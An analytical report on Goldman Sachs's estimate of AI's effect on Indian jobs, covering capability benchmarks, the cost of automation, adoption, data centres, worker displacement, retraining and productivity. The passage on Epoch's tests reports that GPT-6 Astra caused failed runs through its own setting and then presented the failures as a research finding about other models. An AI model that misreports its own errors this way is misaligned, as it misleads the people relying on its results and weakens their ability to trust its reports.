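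But AI may be one reason demand is weak. A bank that tests its own software with AI buys less testing from TCS, and a client that knows its supplier uses AI may insist on a lower price. In both cases the supplier's revenue and hiring slow together and its accounts show weak demand, so company results can't separate the effect of AI from other causes of weak demand.

Work has also moved to multinationals' own offices in India, known as global capability centres. When an American bank moves work from Infosys to its own office in Hyderabad, Infosys loses jobs but India as a whole may not. According to foundit, job advertisements for IT occupations rose by 10% in a year while those from the IT industry fell by 6%, because banks, manufacturers, healthcare companies and these centres are creating more of the jobs. The centres account for 73% of staffing companies' new contracts, according to the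 Indian Staffing Federation (IANS, *India's flexi‑staffing sector posts nearly 8 pc job growth in FY26*, 2026).

This would also help to explain Ohnsorge's finding that India's exports of computer services surged after ChatGPT, at least until mid-2025, while outsourcing advertisements slowed. Foreign demand for Indian computer work was therefore not weak overall. Work that a multinational's Indian office does for its parent company also counts as an export, so exports could boom while the big IT companies barely grew. Rising productivity from AI would produce the same pattern, with more exports from fewer new recruits.

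Beginners gain less from this move than experienced workers do. In foundit's data, hiring grew over the year only for people with seven to ten years' experience, rising 11%.

The strongest evidence that AI is already costing jobs is the type of work that is shrinking. An ordinary slump in client spending should affect most kinds of work, but employers and staffing firms report, and World Bank data show, that the decline is concentrated in testing, routine support, data entry and basic programming. Demand for AI and cybersecurity skills has grown at the same time. AI therefore probably explains a good part of the change in the mix of jobs, while weak demand and the move to multinationals' own offices explain more of the slow growth in headcount at the big IT companies. None of the sources measures how much each factor contributes. Their effects would be easier to separate if client spending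 recovered. If revenue then grew much faster than headcount for several years, weak demand could no longer explain the missing jobs.

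## What could make the estimate too low or too high?

Goldman Sachs estimates that AI could largely do 8–12% of India's non-farm jobs, which can be wrong only if the bank has misjudged AI's abilities or what the jobs involve. The share of jobs actually lost could also differ from this estimate because of AI's cost, how quickly employers adopt it, and trade rules.

### Why does stronger AI add so little?

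In the 2023 paper, Hatzius and colleagues recalculated their US estimate for weaker and stronger AI:

| Scenario | Share of US work exposed |
|---|---|
| Much less powerful AI | 14% |
| Slightly less powerful AI | 20% |
| Base case | 25% |
| Slightly more powerful AI | 26% |
| Much more powerful AI | 27% |
| AI and robots together automate physical tasks | 35% |

In the paper's productivity calculations, the much weaker AI can do tasks only up to level 2 on the 1-to-7 difficulty scale, and the much stronger AI can do tasks up to level 6. If the same levels apply here, raising the limit from 2 to 4 adds 11 percentage points to the estimate, while raising it from 4 to 6 adds only two.

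Raising the difficulty ceiling adds little to the estimate because the list of 13 activities is fixed. A higher ceiling lets AI do harder versions of those activities but doesn't add new ones. About 93% of the work that the strongest AI could do (25 of 27 points) is already at level 4 or below, so an AI that could do everything on the list perfectly would score barely above 27%.

The list leaves out activities such as thinking creatively, solving problems, working with computers and dealing with the public. AI now does some of these well. In the 2023 results, computer and mathematical occupations are only 29% exposed, slightly less than sales jobs at 31%, although programming is the work that AI has changed most.

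The Indian figures level off in the same way, rising from a baseline of 13–15% of tasks to a maximum of 17%. If Sengupta's team also kept the old list, the method can't produce more than 17%, which may be well below the share of tasks AI can do.

Extending the list could affect the number of jobs at risk more than raising the ceiling. Suppose the listed activities make up 45% of a helpline agent's work and dealing with the public makes up another 25%. The agent stays below the 50% cut-off and counts as complemented, however capable AI becomes at those listed activities. If the bank also counted half of the 25% as exposed to AI, exposure would rise to 57.5% and the job would count as at risk.

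The robot scenario drops a different assumption, that AI can't automate outdoor or physical jobs. It adds ten points to the US base case, five times as much as raising the ceiling to level 6. The effect in India could be larger because so many non-farm workers do physical jobs. But Hatzius and colleagues thought physical tasks were less likely to be automated in the near term, and a bricklaying robot would have to cost less than an Indian mason to replace one. The press accounts of the 2026 report mention no such scenario for India.

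### What can AI do at the end of 2026?

The research organisation METR measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can finish. It first times skilled people on each task, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity.

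Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) puts the longest measured time horizon in January 2026 at about five hours. A model released weeks later reached about 12 hours, but the margin of error ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had too few long tasks to test it properly. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing the technology news site The Information, reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months.

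Task length isn't the same as O\*NET's difficulty level, since a tedious task can be long without being hard. But a week of software engineering surely includes a lot of analysis and planning above level 4, so the Indian baseline of levels 3 to 4 is out of date for this kind of work.

METR warns that its results don't mean AI can do a week of anyone's job. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, while most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and results that no program can grade. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers, who would take longer than someone who knows the project.

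The research group Epoch AI tested AI on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised all of their work if a person had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so 22% of its test runs returned no answer. It then reported the failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

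Hong (2026) tested six newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the employee standard.

Epoch's test makes AI look somewhat worse than it is because it leaves out work that AI already does well. Hong and colleagues dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

The chart task is also the closest of Epoch's examples to the jobs at risk in India. Hong and colleagues found that AI did better on clearly defined tasks than on those needing judgement. Similarly, when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A clerk who compares two fields on a form has a clearly defined task. AI's unreliability therefore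 probably protects data-entry clerks less than it protects analysts, teachers and managers, whom the bank mostly counts as complemented by AI.

People disagree about how well benchmark results carry over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's measure with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Both figures come from research work, which is messier than most back-office work, so the gap could be much smaller for an Indian claims processor.

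### Is AI cheaper than an Indian support agent?

Employers have less reason to automate jobs when wages are low, which should slow the replacement of workers at Indian companies serving Indian customers. In export services, a client abroad makes the decision and compares the cost of AI with the outsourcer's price, not the worker's pay.

LimeChat's co-founder put the cost of a customer-care employee at about 33,000 rupees a month, which is $367 at an assumed 90 rupees to the dollar. If the employee works 160 hours a month and handles six text-chat queries an hour, they handle 960 queries a month at a cost of $0.38 each.

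Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million tokens of output for Claude Fable 5.2, one of the most capable AI models (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). A token is a piece of text, usually a little shorter than a word. Suppose the model writes ten replies of 200 tokens each during the chat, and reads 5,000 tokens of instructions, order records and earlier messages before each one. It would read 50,000 tokens in total, costing $0.40, and write 2,000, costing $0.08.

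The price foreign clients pay is harder to find, but industry totals give a rough estimate. Indian outsourcing revenue of $59 billion a year, divided among 1.65 million workers, is about $2,980 a month per worker, or $3.10 per query at the same pace. This is probably too high for a call centre because the average includes better-paid work such as accounting. The two totals also may not cover exactly the same companies.

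| Who or what handles the query | Cost per query |
|---|---|
| Indian agent, cost to a domestic employer | $0.38 |
| Indian agent, at the outsourcing industry's average revenue per worker | up to $3.10 |
| AI agent, Fable 5.2 usage only | $0.48 |

The top model costs a domestic employer slightly more than the worker does, even before other expenses, but it could cost a foreign client less than a sixth as much as the worker. Low Indian wages therefore protect jobs that serve Indian customers more than jobs that serve American ones.

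The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the agent handled three queries an hour, the cost per query would double for both human agents. A company would also have little reason to use such an expensive model for questions about refunds and delivery dates. A model at a tenth of the price would cost about five cents per query, less than even the domestic agent.

But companies pay for more than model usage. Clark's *Will AI Cost More Than Offshore Human Agents in Customer Service?* lists other expenses, such as software to coordinate the AI's steps, systems that look up company documents, and controls on what the AI may do. Companies also still need people for the queries that AI fails to resolve. If AI resolves 70% of queries, every 100 queries cost $48 in Fable usage plus $11.40 for agents to handle the other 30. That totals $59.40, compared with $38 for using agents alone.

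Gartner (2026), a research and consulting company, forecasts that AI will cost over $3 per resolved query by 2030, more than many human agents in offshore consumer call centres. It expects data centres to become more expensive, AI companies to stop selling at a loss, and customer-service departments to give AI more complex work, which uses more tokens. Customer Experience Dive quotes a Gartner analyst who thinks full automation will be "prohibitively expensive for most organizations".

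If Gartner is right, the foreign client's saving would mostly disappear. However, prices have recently been falling. Mowshowitz notes that Fable 5.2 is considerably cheaper than the version it replaced. Gartner assumes that harder work and the end of subsidies will outweigh further price cuts, which is possible but far from certain. A company can also limit its costs by giving AI only the simple queries.

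### How many Indian companies use AI?

The most recent figures cover voice AI, software that talks to customers by phone or helps the people who do. An October 2026 report by Nasscom and the software company Krisp found that 31% of organisations used it in "limited production" and 13% had extended it to several kinds of customer contact, according to Prokerala's *Voice AI adoption scales up in India* (2026). Banks, insurers, telecom companies and online retailers are ahead in adopting it because they get many repetitive calls.

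In the survey, 61% of the organisations reported saving more than 20% on each "eligible" interaction. Free Press Journal's *Voice AI Gains Momentum In India* (2026) adds that 68% recovered their investment within six to 24 months. Automation can therefore save money even at Indian wages, though "eligible" presumably excludes the calls that AI handles badly. Krisp sells voice AI, and companies that have tried such software are more likely to answer a survey about it, so the true adoption rate among Indian companies is probably lower than the survey's figure.

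The share of companies that have adopted AI also isn't the share of workers who use it. A bank with one voice agent counts as an adopter even if nearly all its clerks work as before. A survey of organisations largely misses shopkeepers, drivers and other self-employed people, many of whom may use chatbots on their phones.

Goldman Sachs's economists have generally expected poorer countries to adopt AI slowly, and Hatzius and colleagues thought emerging economies would feel its effects later than the United States. In an older Goldman Sachs article, Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani noted that electric motors and personal computers affected national productivity only once about half of the relevant businesses had adopted them, more than a decade after their invention. AI could spread faster because it needs no new factory wiring. But companies still have to rewrite procedures and contracts,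 and Indian companies may be slower to do this where labour is cheap.

If adoption is slow, fewer of the at-risk jobs will disappear in any given year, and workers will have more time to retire or move.

### Does India have enough data centres?

Goldman Sachs warns that India needs more data centres, computing power, electricity and water to benefit fully from AI. The bank puts India's share of the world's data-centre capacity at about 1%, according to HRKatha and Business Today.

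Other estimates are higher. The research firm Rubix Data Sciences puts India's share at 3–4%, with 1.5 gigawatts (GW) of data-centre capacity installed in 2025, according to *Here’s how AI is driving India's data centre investment pipeline* (2026). Capacity is measured by the electricity the equipment can draw. IANS's *India's data centre market to touch $6.8 billion by FY30* (2026) puts India's share of the global market at 2–3% in the 2026 financial year.

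These shares imply very different global totals. If 1.5 GW is 3–4% of the total, the world has 38–50 GW, but if it is 1%, the world has 150 GW. The sources must define a data centre differently, or the bank may be comparing only the centres equipped for AI. According to *India Data Centre Capacity to Hit 12 GW by 2030* (2026), the consultancy Wood Mackenzie counts 2.2 GW in India in 2025, but only 275 megawatts, about an eighth, is dedicated to AI. India's share is small by any of these measures, so the bank's point doesn't depend on the exact figure.

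India is building data centres quickly. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have committed $80.5 billion, and foreign cloud companies get a tax holiday until 2047, according to *India Emerges as Global Data Centre Hub* (2026), which summarises a report by the brokerage ICICI Securities. Forecasts of capacity in 2030 range from 6.5 GW (Rubix) to 12 GW (Wood Mackenzie).

Both would require much faster construction than India has managed so far. IANS's *India’s data centre capacity expected to jump to 6 GW by 2029* (2026) puts capacity at 1.6 GW in June 2026, so even its forecast would require nearly 1.5 GW of new capacity a year. India added 0.39 GW in 2025, according to Rubix. Wood Mackenzie considers unreliable power a bigger obstacle than land. ICICI Securities warns of delays in connecting new centres to the grid and expects water consumption to more than double by 2030.

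#### Using models from abroad

Companies in India can use AI that runs abroad, so a shortage of Indian data centres matters much less than it otherwise would. A company in Pune can send a customer's question to a data centre in Singapore or Virginia and get the answer in seconds. Distance matters somewhat more for phone calls, where even short pauses are annoying. Companies that must keep customer records in India may also need a model that runs there. Otherwise the main constraint is the price of using AI, which depends on the world's supply of computing power more than on India's.

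India's shortage of data centres would do little to protect the export jobs most at risk. If an American bank replaces its helpline staff in Bengaluru with software, that software can run in America. The shortage could, however, slow the growth of Indian companies that want to sell AI services or run their own models. India's infrastructure problems are therefore a better reason to doubt the gains from AI than to doubt the number of jobs at risk.

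### Could trade rules cost India jobs?

HRKatha reports that Goldman Sachs also sees protectionism and limits on sending data across borders as threats, particularly in India's main export markets. Call centres and claims processors need foreign customers' names, accounts and medical records. If a country stopped companies from sending such data to India, India would lose the jobs even if AI could do none of the work.

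Those losses would be outside the 8–12%, but the two could overlap in practice. A company that has to bring its helpline home would face higher wages there, which would make AI more attractive. Limits on data leaving India would make AI less attractive, because Indian companies would find it harder to use foreign models.

Governments could also protect human agents' jobs. Gartner expects new rules on AI to increase the amount of customer service involving a person by 30% by 2028. India would benefit if companies could hire those people anywhere, but not if governments required them to be in the customer's country. The press accounts mention no specific law, so it is hard to estimate how many jobs the bank's warning covers.

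### Which way does each factor push?

In the table below, "up" means the true number is probably higher than the 8–12% estimate implies, and "down" means it is probably lower. The middle column is blank for costs, adoption and trade rules because they affect only the number of jobs lost.

| Factor | Jobs AI could do | Jobs actually lost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI exceeds difficulty levels 3–4 | Up | Up | Strong for software; weak on how many Indian jobs it affects |
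| The 2023 list omits work AI can now do | Up | Up | Strong for the US method; unclear whether the Indian team kept the list |
| Robots automate physical work | Up | Up, but later | Weak: one US scenario from 2023 |
| AI is unreliable at open-ended work | Down | Down | Strong, but from research work rather than Indian offices |
| Indian wages are low | – | Down, mainly in domestic services | Moderate: rough cost estimates, and some firms already save money |
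| Foreign clients compare AI with outsourcers' prices | – | Up in export services | Moderate: the price gap is large but uncertain |
| Companies adopt AI slowly | – | Down in the early years | Moderate: past technologies and a survey co-written by a vendor |
| AI services become more expensive | – | Down | Weak: a forecast that recent model prices contradict |
| India lacks data centres, power and water | – | Slightly down | Strong on the shortage; weak on any effect on jobs |
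| Countries restrict data flows and services trade | – | Up or down | Weak: a general warning without named laws |

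## Where would displaced workers go?

Goldman Sachs projects that AI will reduce employment in office and sales work and increase it in manual work. Based on percentages in ANI's story *Gen-AI Impact on India Jobs*, four occupational groups would lose jobs equal to 9% of non-farm employment, and three others would gain the same number. With 351 million non-farm workers, that is about 31.5 million jobs lost and as many gained.

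| Occupational group | Projected change, as a share of non-farm jobs | Workers, in millions | Group's share of non-farm workers, 2025 | Implied change in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical support workers | −3% | −10.5 | 4% | about −75% |
| Professionals | −3% | −10.5 | 10% | about −30% |
| Service and sales workers | −2% | −7 | 22% | about −10% |
| Technicians | −1% | −3.5 | 5% | about −20% |
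| Physical occupations | +4% | +14 | 24% | about +17% |
| Craft and trade workers | +3% | +10.5 | 30%, with machine operators | about +17%, with machine operators |
| Plant and machine operators | +2% | +7 | | |

The group sizes are calculated from the labour survey figures in Ahmed and colleagues. "Physical occupations" presumably means the official classification's "elementary occupations", such as labourers, cleaners and kitchen helpers. Machine operators include drivers.

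ANI's wording is ambiguous, but the reading used in the table, in which each figure is a share of all non-farm jobs, fits best. The percentages can't be the sizes of the groups, since service and sales workers make up far more than 2% of non-farm workers. They could be changes within each group, with clerical employment falling by 3% of its own level, but then the four shrinking groups would lose only about 3 million jobs, which is hard to reconcile with the 28–42 million that the bank estimates are at risk.

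Four other press accounts give no percentages for the groups, but most support the direction of the shifts. HRKatha reports falling employment in the same four groups and writes that demand for manual workers "could increase". Business Today and Rediff are similarly cautious. IANS instead writes that physical and machine work could see "limited impact from AI", which suggests that these jobs would stay much as they are.

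The implied fall in clerical work is also very steep by historical standards. Goldman Sachs found that employment in 25 US occupations hit especially hard by technology, including data entry, payroll, bookkeeping and bank teller jobs, fell by an average of 25% in five years, according to Zhao Ying in *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. At that pace, India's clerical workforce would take more than 20 years to shrink by three-quarters. Either the bank's estimate covers a very long period, or the 3% represents clerks whose work AI could do, many of whom would keep their jobs.

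### Is the lack of a net loss a finding?

The gains and losses in ANI's figures cancel out exactly, so the figures include no net job loss. This may be because the bank projected each group's share of employment. Shares always add up to 100%, so changes in them must add up to zero.

Suppose an economy has 20 clerks and 80 builders. AI replaces ten of the clerks, and none of them finds another job. The clerks' share of employment falls from 20% to 11%, and the builders' share rises from 80% to 89% even though nobody has hired a builder.

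Alternatively, Sengupta's team may have assumed that everyone who loses a job finds another. The balance would be a finding only if the team had calculated how many manual workers India will need, and the press accounts don't mention such a calculation. Because seven figures were rounded to whole percentages, their total could also be off by as much as 3.5 points, or 12 million jobs, in either direction.

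Business Today attributes the growth in manual jobs to the difficulty of automating manual and interpersonal skills. That explains why masons would keep their jobs, but not why more masons would be needed. Employment in these jobs could grow in two ways. If AI makes Indians richer, they may build more houses and buy more goods, which would raise both employment and pay in manual work. If displaced office workers have nowhere else to go, they may take manual jobs for less money, which would raise employment but lower pay. ANI's figures are compatible with either explanation.

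Ahmed and colleagues found that elementary occupations added about 23 million jobs between 2018–19 and 2025, more than any other non-farm group, but had the slowest wage growth of the manual groups. They suggest this could be partly because people took such work for lack of alternatives.

### Could India create that many jobs?

India already needs 10 million new jobs a year by Goldman Sachs's estimate, according to Outlook Business' *India Needs to Create 10 Million Jobs Annually*. If that figure excludes people displaced by AI, and if AI displaced 31.5 million over ten years, the country would need about 13 million new jobs a year.

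India has come close to that pace before. Outlook Business cites central bank data showing that the country created 196 million jobs in 23 years. Around two-thirds of them came in the most recent decade, about 13 million a year, but those include farm jobs. Ahmed and colleagues count 62 million new non-farm jobs over seven years, or about 9 million a year.

Recent employment trends also run counter to the bank's projection. Until about 2019, workers were leaving farms for construction and services, but between 2018–19 and 2025, agriculture added more than 40 million workers, nearly all of them self-employed. Some displaced office workers might turn to farming, since a family farm can take in a relative without an employer creating a job. They would leave the non-farm workforce without being counted as unemployed.

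### How do pay and security compare?

Moving from a salaried job to manual work would usually mean a large pay cut. The table uses the National Statistics Office's average earnings for each type of employment. The office reports casual labourers' earnings by the day, so the table assumes 25 days of paid work a month, which many won't get.

| Type of work, 2025 | Men, rupees a month | Women, rupees a month |
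|---|---|---|
| Regular salaried work | 24,217 | 18,353 |
| Self-employment | 17,914 | 6,374 |
| Casual labour, 25 days a month | 11,375 | 7,875 |

On these averages, a man who went from salaried work to casual labour would lose 53% of his pay, and a woman 57%. The gap for office workers is probably larger, since the salaried group also includes cleaners and factory workers. For women, the self-employment figure partly reflects shorter hours. In cities, self-employed women work about 17.5 fewer hours a week than self-employed men.

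How much pay displaced workers would lose depends on the jobs they leave. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the median professional earned 929 rupees a day in 2025 and the median service and sales worker 328, after adjusting for inflation since 2017. Clerks' pay is closer to that of high-skilled workers, while sales workers earn little more than manual workers. A shop assistant who became a driver might lose nothing, but a bookkeeper who became a building labourer would take a large pay cut.

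The kind of manual work matters too. Nearly all the recent growth in elementary occupations was in paid employment, mainly labouring, cleaning and kitchen work, while growth among craft workers and machine operators was mostly in self-employment. Outside farming, self-employed people without employees earned an average of 427 rupees a day in the same 2017 prices. An electrician or driver with steady customers can do reasonably well, but must first buy tools or a vehicle and earns nothing when there is no work.

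Office jobs can be insecure. In 2025, 58.2% of salaried workers had no written contract, 47.3% had no paid leave and 51.7% had no social security benefits such as a pension, according to Infinity Compliance's *Unemployment rate falls to 3.1% in 2025; labour participation and wages improve*. About half of salaried workers therefore have few formal protections to lose, but unlike casual labourers, they have a regular monthly income.

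Women may find the shift harder than men. Ahmed and colleagues calculate that the average woman's job is 15% or 35% more exposed to AI than the average man's, depending on which index of exposure is used. Several of the growing occupations, such as driving, employ very few women in India. A woman who loses an office job may therefore be more likely than a man to stop looking for work, in which case she wouldn't count as unemployed.

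### What would a graduate do?

Educated Indians already have more trouble finding work than others. In 2025, unemployment was 6.5% among people with at least a secondary education, compared with 3.1% for everyone aged 15 and over. Among people aged 15 to 29, it was 9.9% overall and 13.6% in cities. The National Statistics Office's press note gives no unemployment rate for graduates alone, but it reports that 79.1% of male graduates were working, compared with 82.7% of men with a diploma or certificate.

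Unemployment among the educated can be high even when there are jobs. A family that has paid for a degree may be able to support a son or daughter who turns down labouring work and waits for an office job, while poorer people have to take whatever work they can get. If AI removes some office jobs, many graduates will probably wait longer before they consider working on a building site.

The financial return on education is also falling. Ahmed and colleagues compared workers' wages with those of people who hadn't finished eighth grade, allowing for age, gender and industry. Between 2018–19 and 2025, the wage advantage fell by 9 percentage points for people who had finished school and by 4 points for those with a college degree or diploma. A graduate who moved into manual work would lose most of the remaining advantage, and might compete with people who have done the job for years.

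There is little evidence on how individual Indians move between occupations. Ahmed and colleagues compare the size of each occupation in different years, which shows net changes but not who moved where. The net changes can also be misleading. For example, the number of self-employed managers fell by about 18 million while the number of self-employed service and sales workers rose by a similar amount, probably because the survey started putting small shopkeepers in a different category. Since January 2025, the survey has visited the same households in four consecutive months, which can show someone losing a job but is too short a period to follow a career change.

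Ahmed and colleagues find that, in paid employment, low-skilled jobs grew fastest, some high-skilled jobs grew modestly and the share of medium-skilled jobs didn't grow. They warn that medium-skilled workers displaced by AI could end up in low-skilled jobs and that satisfying the aspirations of displaced high-skilled workers "will be a challenge". Clerical work still added about 3 million jobs over the period, so the fall that Goldman Sachs projects would reverse the recent trend.

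### What happened to displaced Americans?

Goldman Sachs has better evidence from the United States, and it is not encouraging. Its economists Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels used surveys that followed more than 20,000 people, some born in the 1950s and 1960s and others in the 1980s. They identified the occupations that lost the most jobs to technology in each decade, then tracked what happened to the workers.

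*Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the 'scarring' effects* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that workers who lost jobs in occupations disrupted by technology took about a month longer to find work than people who lost jobs in more stable occupations. Their pay in the new job also fell by over 3% more. Over ten years, their real earnings grew by nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who had never lost a job. The main cause was "occupational downgrading", meaning that the workers ended up in more routine jobs because technology had made their skills less valuable.

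Early data on AI look similar. Americans who have lost jobs in AI-exposed occupations since 2025 took about a month longer than other displaced workers to find a new one, according to *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026). They were also about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. Workers aged 35 and over took about five weeks longer than other displaced workers to return to full-time work, and younger ones about three weeks longer. These people lost their jobs very recently, so it is too early to know how long the damage will last.

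In the historical data, young, urban, college-educated Americans displaced by technology had earnings losses about half as large as those of other displaced workers. They recovered by moving up into jobs with more analytical work. Bengaluru's call-centre agents are also young, urban and college-educated, but they would have fewer such jobs to move into if professional and technical employment in India shrinks, as Goldman Sachs expects. The growth it projects is in jobs that make little use of a degree.

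Many displaced workers in India can't afford to spend months looking for a job, so they may end up with lower pay rather than longer unemployment.

### The case for optimism

SightsIn Plus, a trade site, summarises an argument Goldman Sachs economists often make, that past technologies eliminated some jobs but created occupations nobody had imagined. A projection that uses today's list of occupations can't include such jobs. Some of India's displaced clerks could find work in new occupations that suits them better than labouring.

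India's six largest listed IT companies cut about 64,000 jobs over the past three years, while the wider industry, including multinationals' Indian offices, added nearly 700,000, according to IANS's coverage of the Goldman Sachs report. Many people who left the big companies probably moved to similar or better jobs. But 700,000 is only about 2% of the 31.5 million jobs that could be at risk, and a payroll clerk in a small town can't easily move into software.

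AI can also increase employment at the companies that use it. If it lets a firm produce more cheaply, the firm can lower its prices, win more customers and hire more people. Menaka Hampole and colleagues found evidence of this in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (2025), which covers the United States from 2010 to 2023. Demand for the occupations most exposed to AI fell relative to demand for less exposed ones. But firms that used AI became more productive and employed more people overall, which offset much of the loss.

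Nearly all of that period came before ChatGPT, when AI at work mostly meant machine-learning software that predicted, sorted or recommended things and took over parts of jobs. Today's agents can handle whole customer queries or programming tasks, so they may replace more workers for the same gain in output. The growth may also happen in a different country from the job losses. An American insurer that uses AI to process claims and then expands may hire more salespeople in Ohio while its contractor in Pune lays off claims processors.

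More recent US data suggest that jobs added where AI helps workers only partly make up for the jobs it replaces. Goldman Sachs estimated in April 2026 that the net effect over the previous year was to reduce US job growth by about 16,000 jobs a month, a small change that added about 0.1 percentage points to the unemployment rate.

Joseph Briggs makes the most concrete argument that displaced workers could find new jobs. He expects AI to displace 15 million Americans over ten years, in an economy that already creates around 30 million jobs a year and destroys 29 million. A 5% faster pace of job creation would absorb everyone, according to the Miami Herald. That would add 1.5 million jobs a year, or 15 million in ten years, but the extra jobs may not appear or may not suit the people who need them. Bu Shuqing's *AI就业冲击已初现裂缝* reports that Goldman Sachs's own researchers quote a warning from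 the economist Daron Acemoglu that no general law of economics guarantees that job creation will keep up with job destruction.

### Who could make adoption gradual?

Sengupta argued in his Bloomberg interview of 14 August 2026 that if India adopts AI gradually, the productivity gains could outweigh the job losses over five years. Business Today reports that this depends on "correctly sequencing" adoption. In its July report, the bank had advised using AI first to make workers more productive and only later to replace them.

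In the bank's US research, the rise in unemployment depends heavily on how fast companies adopt AI. According to Zhao, each 1% gain in productivity from technology has temporarily raised unemployment by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points, an effect that fades after about two years. Goldman Sachs expects a 15% productivity gain in the US. Spread evenly over ten years, that would be 1.5% a year, adding about half a point to unemployment annually while earlier increases faded. Over three years, it would be 5% a year, adding 1.5 to 2 points each year.

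Gradual adoption also lets companies cut staff without layoffs. If 6% of a firm's clerks retire or resign each year and it doesn't replace them, it will have about 27% fewer clerks after five years, but young people looking for their first job will lose those openings. In the 25 hardest-hit US occupations, however, most of the decline came from more people leaving or losing their jobs. The annual rate of departures rose in 19 of them, by an average of 3.8 percentage points, while hiring fell in only 13, by an average of 0.7 points.

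Companies that adopt a technology slowly may still cut jobs suddenly. Briggs found that they have tended to save automation layoffs for downturns, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*. In the 40-year data, workers displaced by technology spent longer unemployed than other displaced workers, and a recession widened that gap by about three weeks. India could therefore have several years in which AI appears only to help people, followed by heavy job losses in the next slump.

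The interview coverage leaves out who would put the bank's advice into practice. No single company has much reason to follow it. If one outsourcer keeps all its staff while a rival replaces half of its own with AI and cuts prices, the first may lose its clients and then have to cut staff too. Foreign clients have much of the influence over export services, and they have no particular reason to protect Indian jobs.

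The Indian government has the most control over the order in which AI is adopted in its own operations. It runs the postal service, which Goldman Sachs lists among the services most at risk, and owns several of the country's largest banks. It could give postal clerks and bank staff AI tools and let their numbers fall as people retire. When awarding public contracts, it could also favour suppliers that keep their workers. Applying the same policy to private call centres would be much harder and could send work abroad.

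The claim that gains outweigh losses also doesn't specify who receives the gains. If AI raises a bank's profits by more than its former clerks lose in wages, India as a whole is richer even though the clerks are poorer. The clerks benefit only if they find comparable work or the government transfers some of the money to them.

### What is India doing for displaced workers?

NITI Aayog wants India to create a national "AI Talent Mission". The foreword to its proposal says that whether India loses or gains tech jobs by 2031 depends on choices made now, and calls for "urgency, vision, and national coordination". NITI Aayog bases its case on the country's more than 9 million technology and customer-service professionals. Most of the people Goldman Sachs counts as at risk work elsewhere, so even a successful mission for the tech workforce would not reach them.

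Ahmed and colleagues suggest a broader approach, with training linked to particular industries so that clerks, technicians and customer-service staff learn to use AI in their own occupations. They also want more support for medium-skilled jobs such as repairer, nursing associate and supervisor. These jobs would probably suit a displaced office worker better than labouring. Between 2018–19 and 2025, India added 1.7–1.8 million nursing and midwifery associates and nearly 1.1 million electrical and electronics installers and repairers. For people who end up in low-skilled work, Ahmed and colleagues recommend formal contracts and credit for very small businesses.

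Scale is a serious obstacle to any retraining plan. Only 4.2% of Indians aged 15 to 59 have received formal vocational training or are receiving it now, according to the National Statistics Office. That is about 37 million people. Retraining 31.5 million displaced workers would mean training almost that many again.

Retraining seems to help somewhat. In the American data, displaced workers who took a vocational or technical course within three years had about 2 percentage points more wage growth over the following decade and were 10 points less likely to become unemployed again. The extra wage growth offsets only about a fifth of the nearly 10 points that displaced workers lose compared with people who never lost a job. Some of the benefit may reflect who enrols, since those workers may be more motivated or have more savings. The effect on unemployment is larger and may matter more in India,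 where losing a job twice could exhaust a family's savings.

Trainees also need something to live on, and India has no general unemployment benefit. Under its Industrial Relations Code, in force since November 2025, an employer who retrenches a worker must pay 15 days' wages into a reskilling fund for that worker. For a man on the average salary, that is about 12,000 rupees. A self-employed bookkeeper whose clients switch to software has no employer to make the payment.

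## How much could productivity and growth gain?

Goldman Sachs estimates that generative AI will add about 0.4 percentage points to India's annual growth in labour productivity, or output per worker, over ten years. The range is 0.1 to 0.8 points. Business Today attributes the range to uncertainty about how complex a task AI can perform, and HRKatha also mentions the pace of adoption.

IANS reported the baseline and the upper end but left out the lower end of 0.1. NewKerala's summary of the same story, *AI to Benefit 48% of India's Non-Agricultural Workforce*, gives the range as 0.4–0.8 points, which presents the bank's central estimate as its minimum.

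An extra 0.4 percentage points of productivity growth a year would make output per worker about 4% higher after ten years than without AI. The gain would be about 1% at 0.1 points a year and about 8% at 0.8 points.

India's productivity already grows much faster than that. According to Business Standard's *AI gains may translate into income growth in 5 years for India* (2026), an interview with Bloomberg Economics chief economist Tom Orlik, Bloomberg Economics forecasts GDP growth of 6.9% this year. Employment has grown by about 13 million a year over the past decade, or roughly 2% of the workforce, which leaves productivity growth of a little under 5%. This figure is approximate because it combines a one-year forecast with a ten-year average. At 4.7% a year, output per worker rises by 58% in a decade, and at 5.1% it rises by 64%, so the whole gain from AI would equal about ten months of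 ordinary growth.

The ten years may not have started yet, because in the bank's 2023 global paper they begin when about half of businesses have adopted generative AI. Indian press accounts refer to "the next decade", but if Sengupta's team used the same starting point, most of the gain would come later than that phrase implies.

### Where would the extra output come from?

Hatzius and colleagues (2023) add up three effects:

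- Employers save labour costs because AI does work they used to pay people for.
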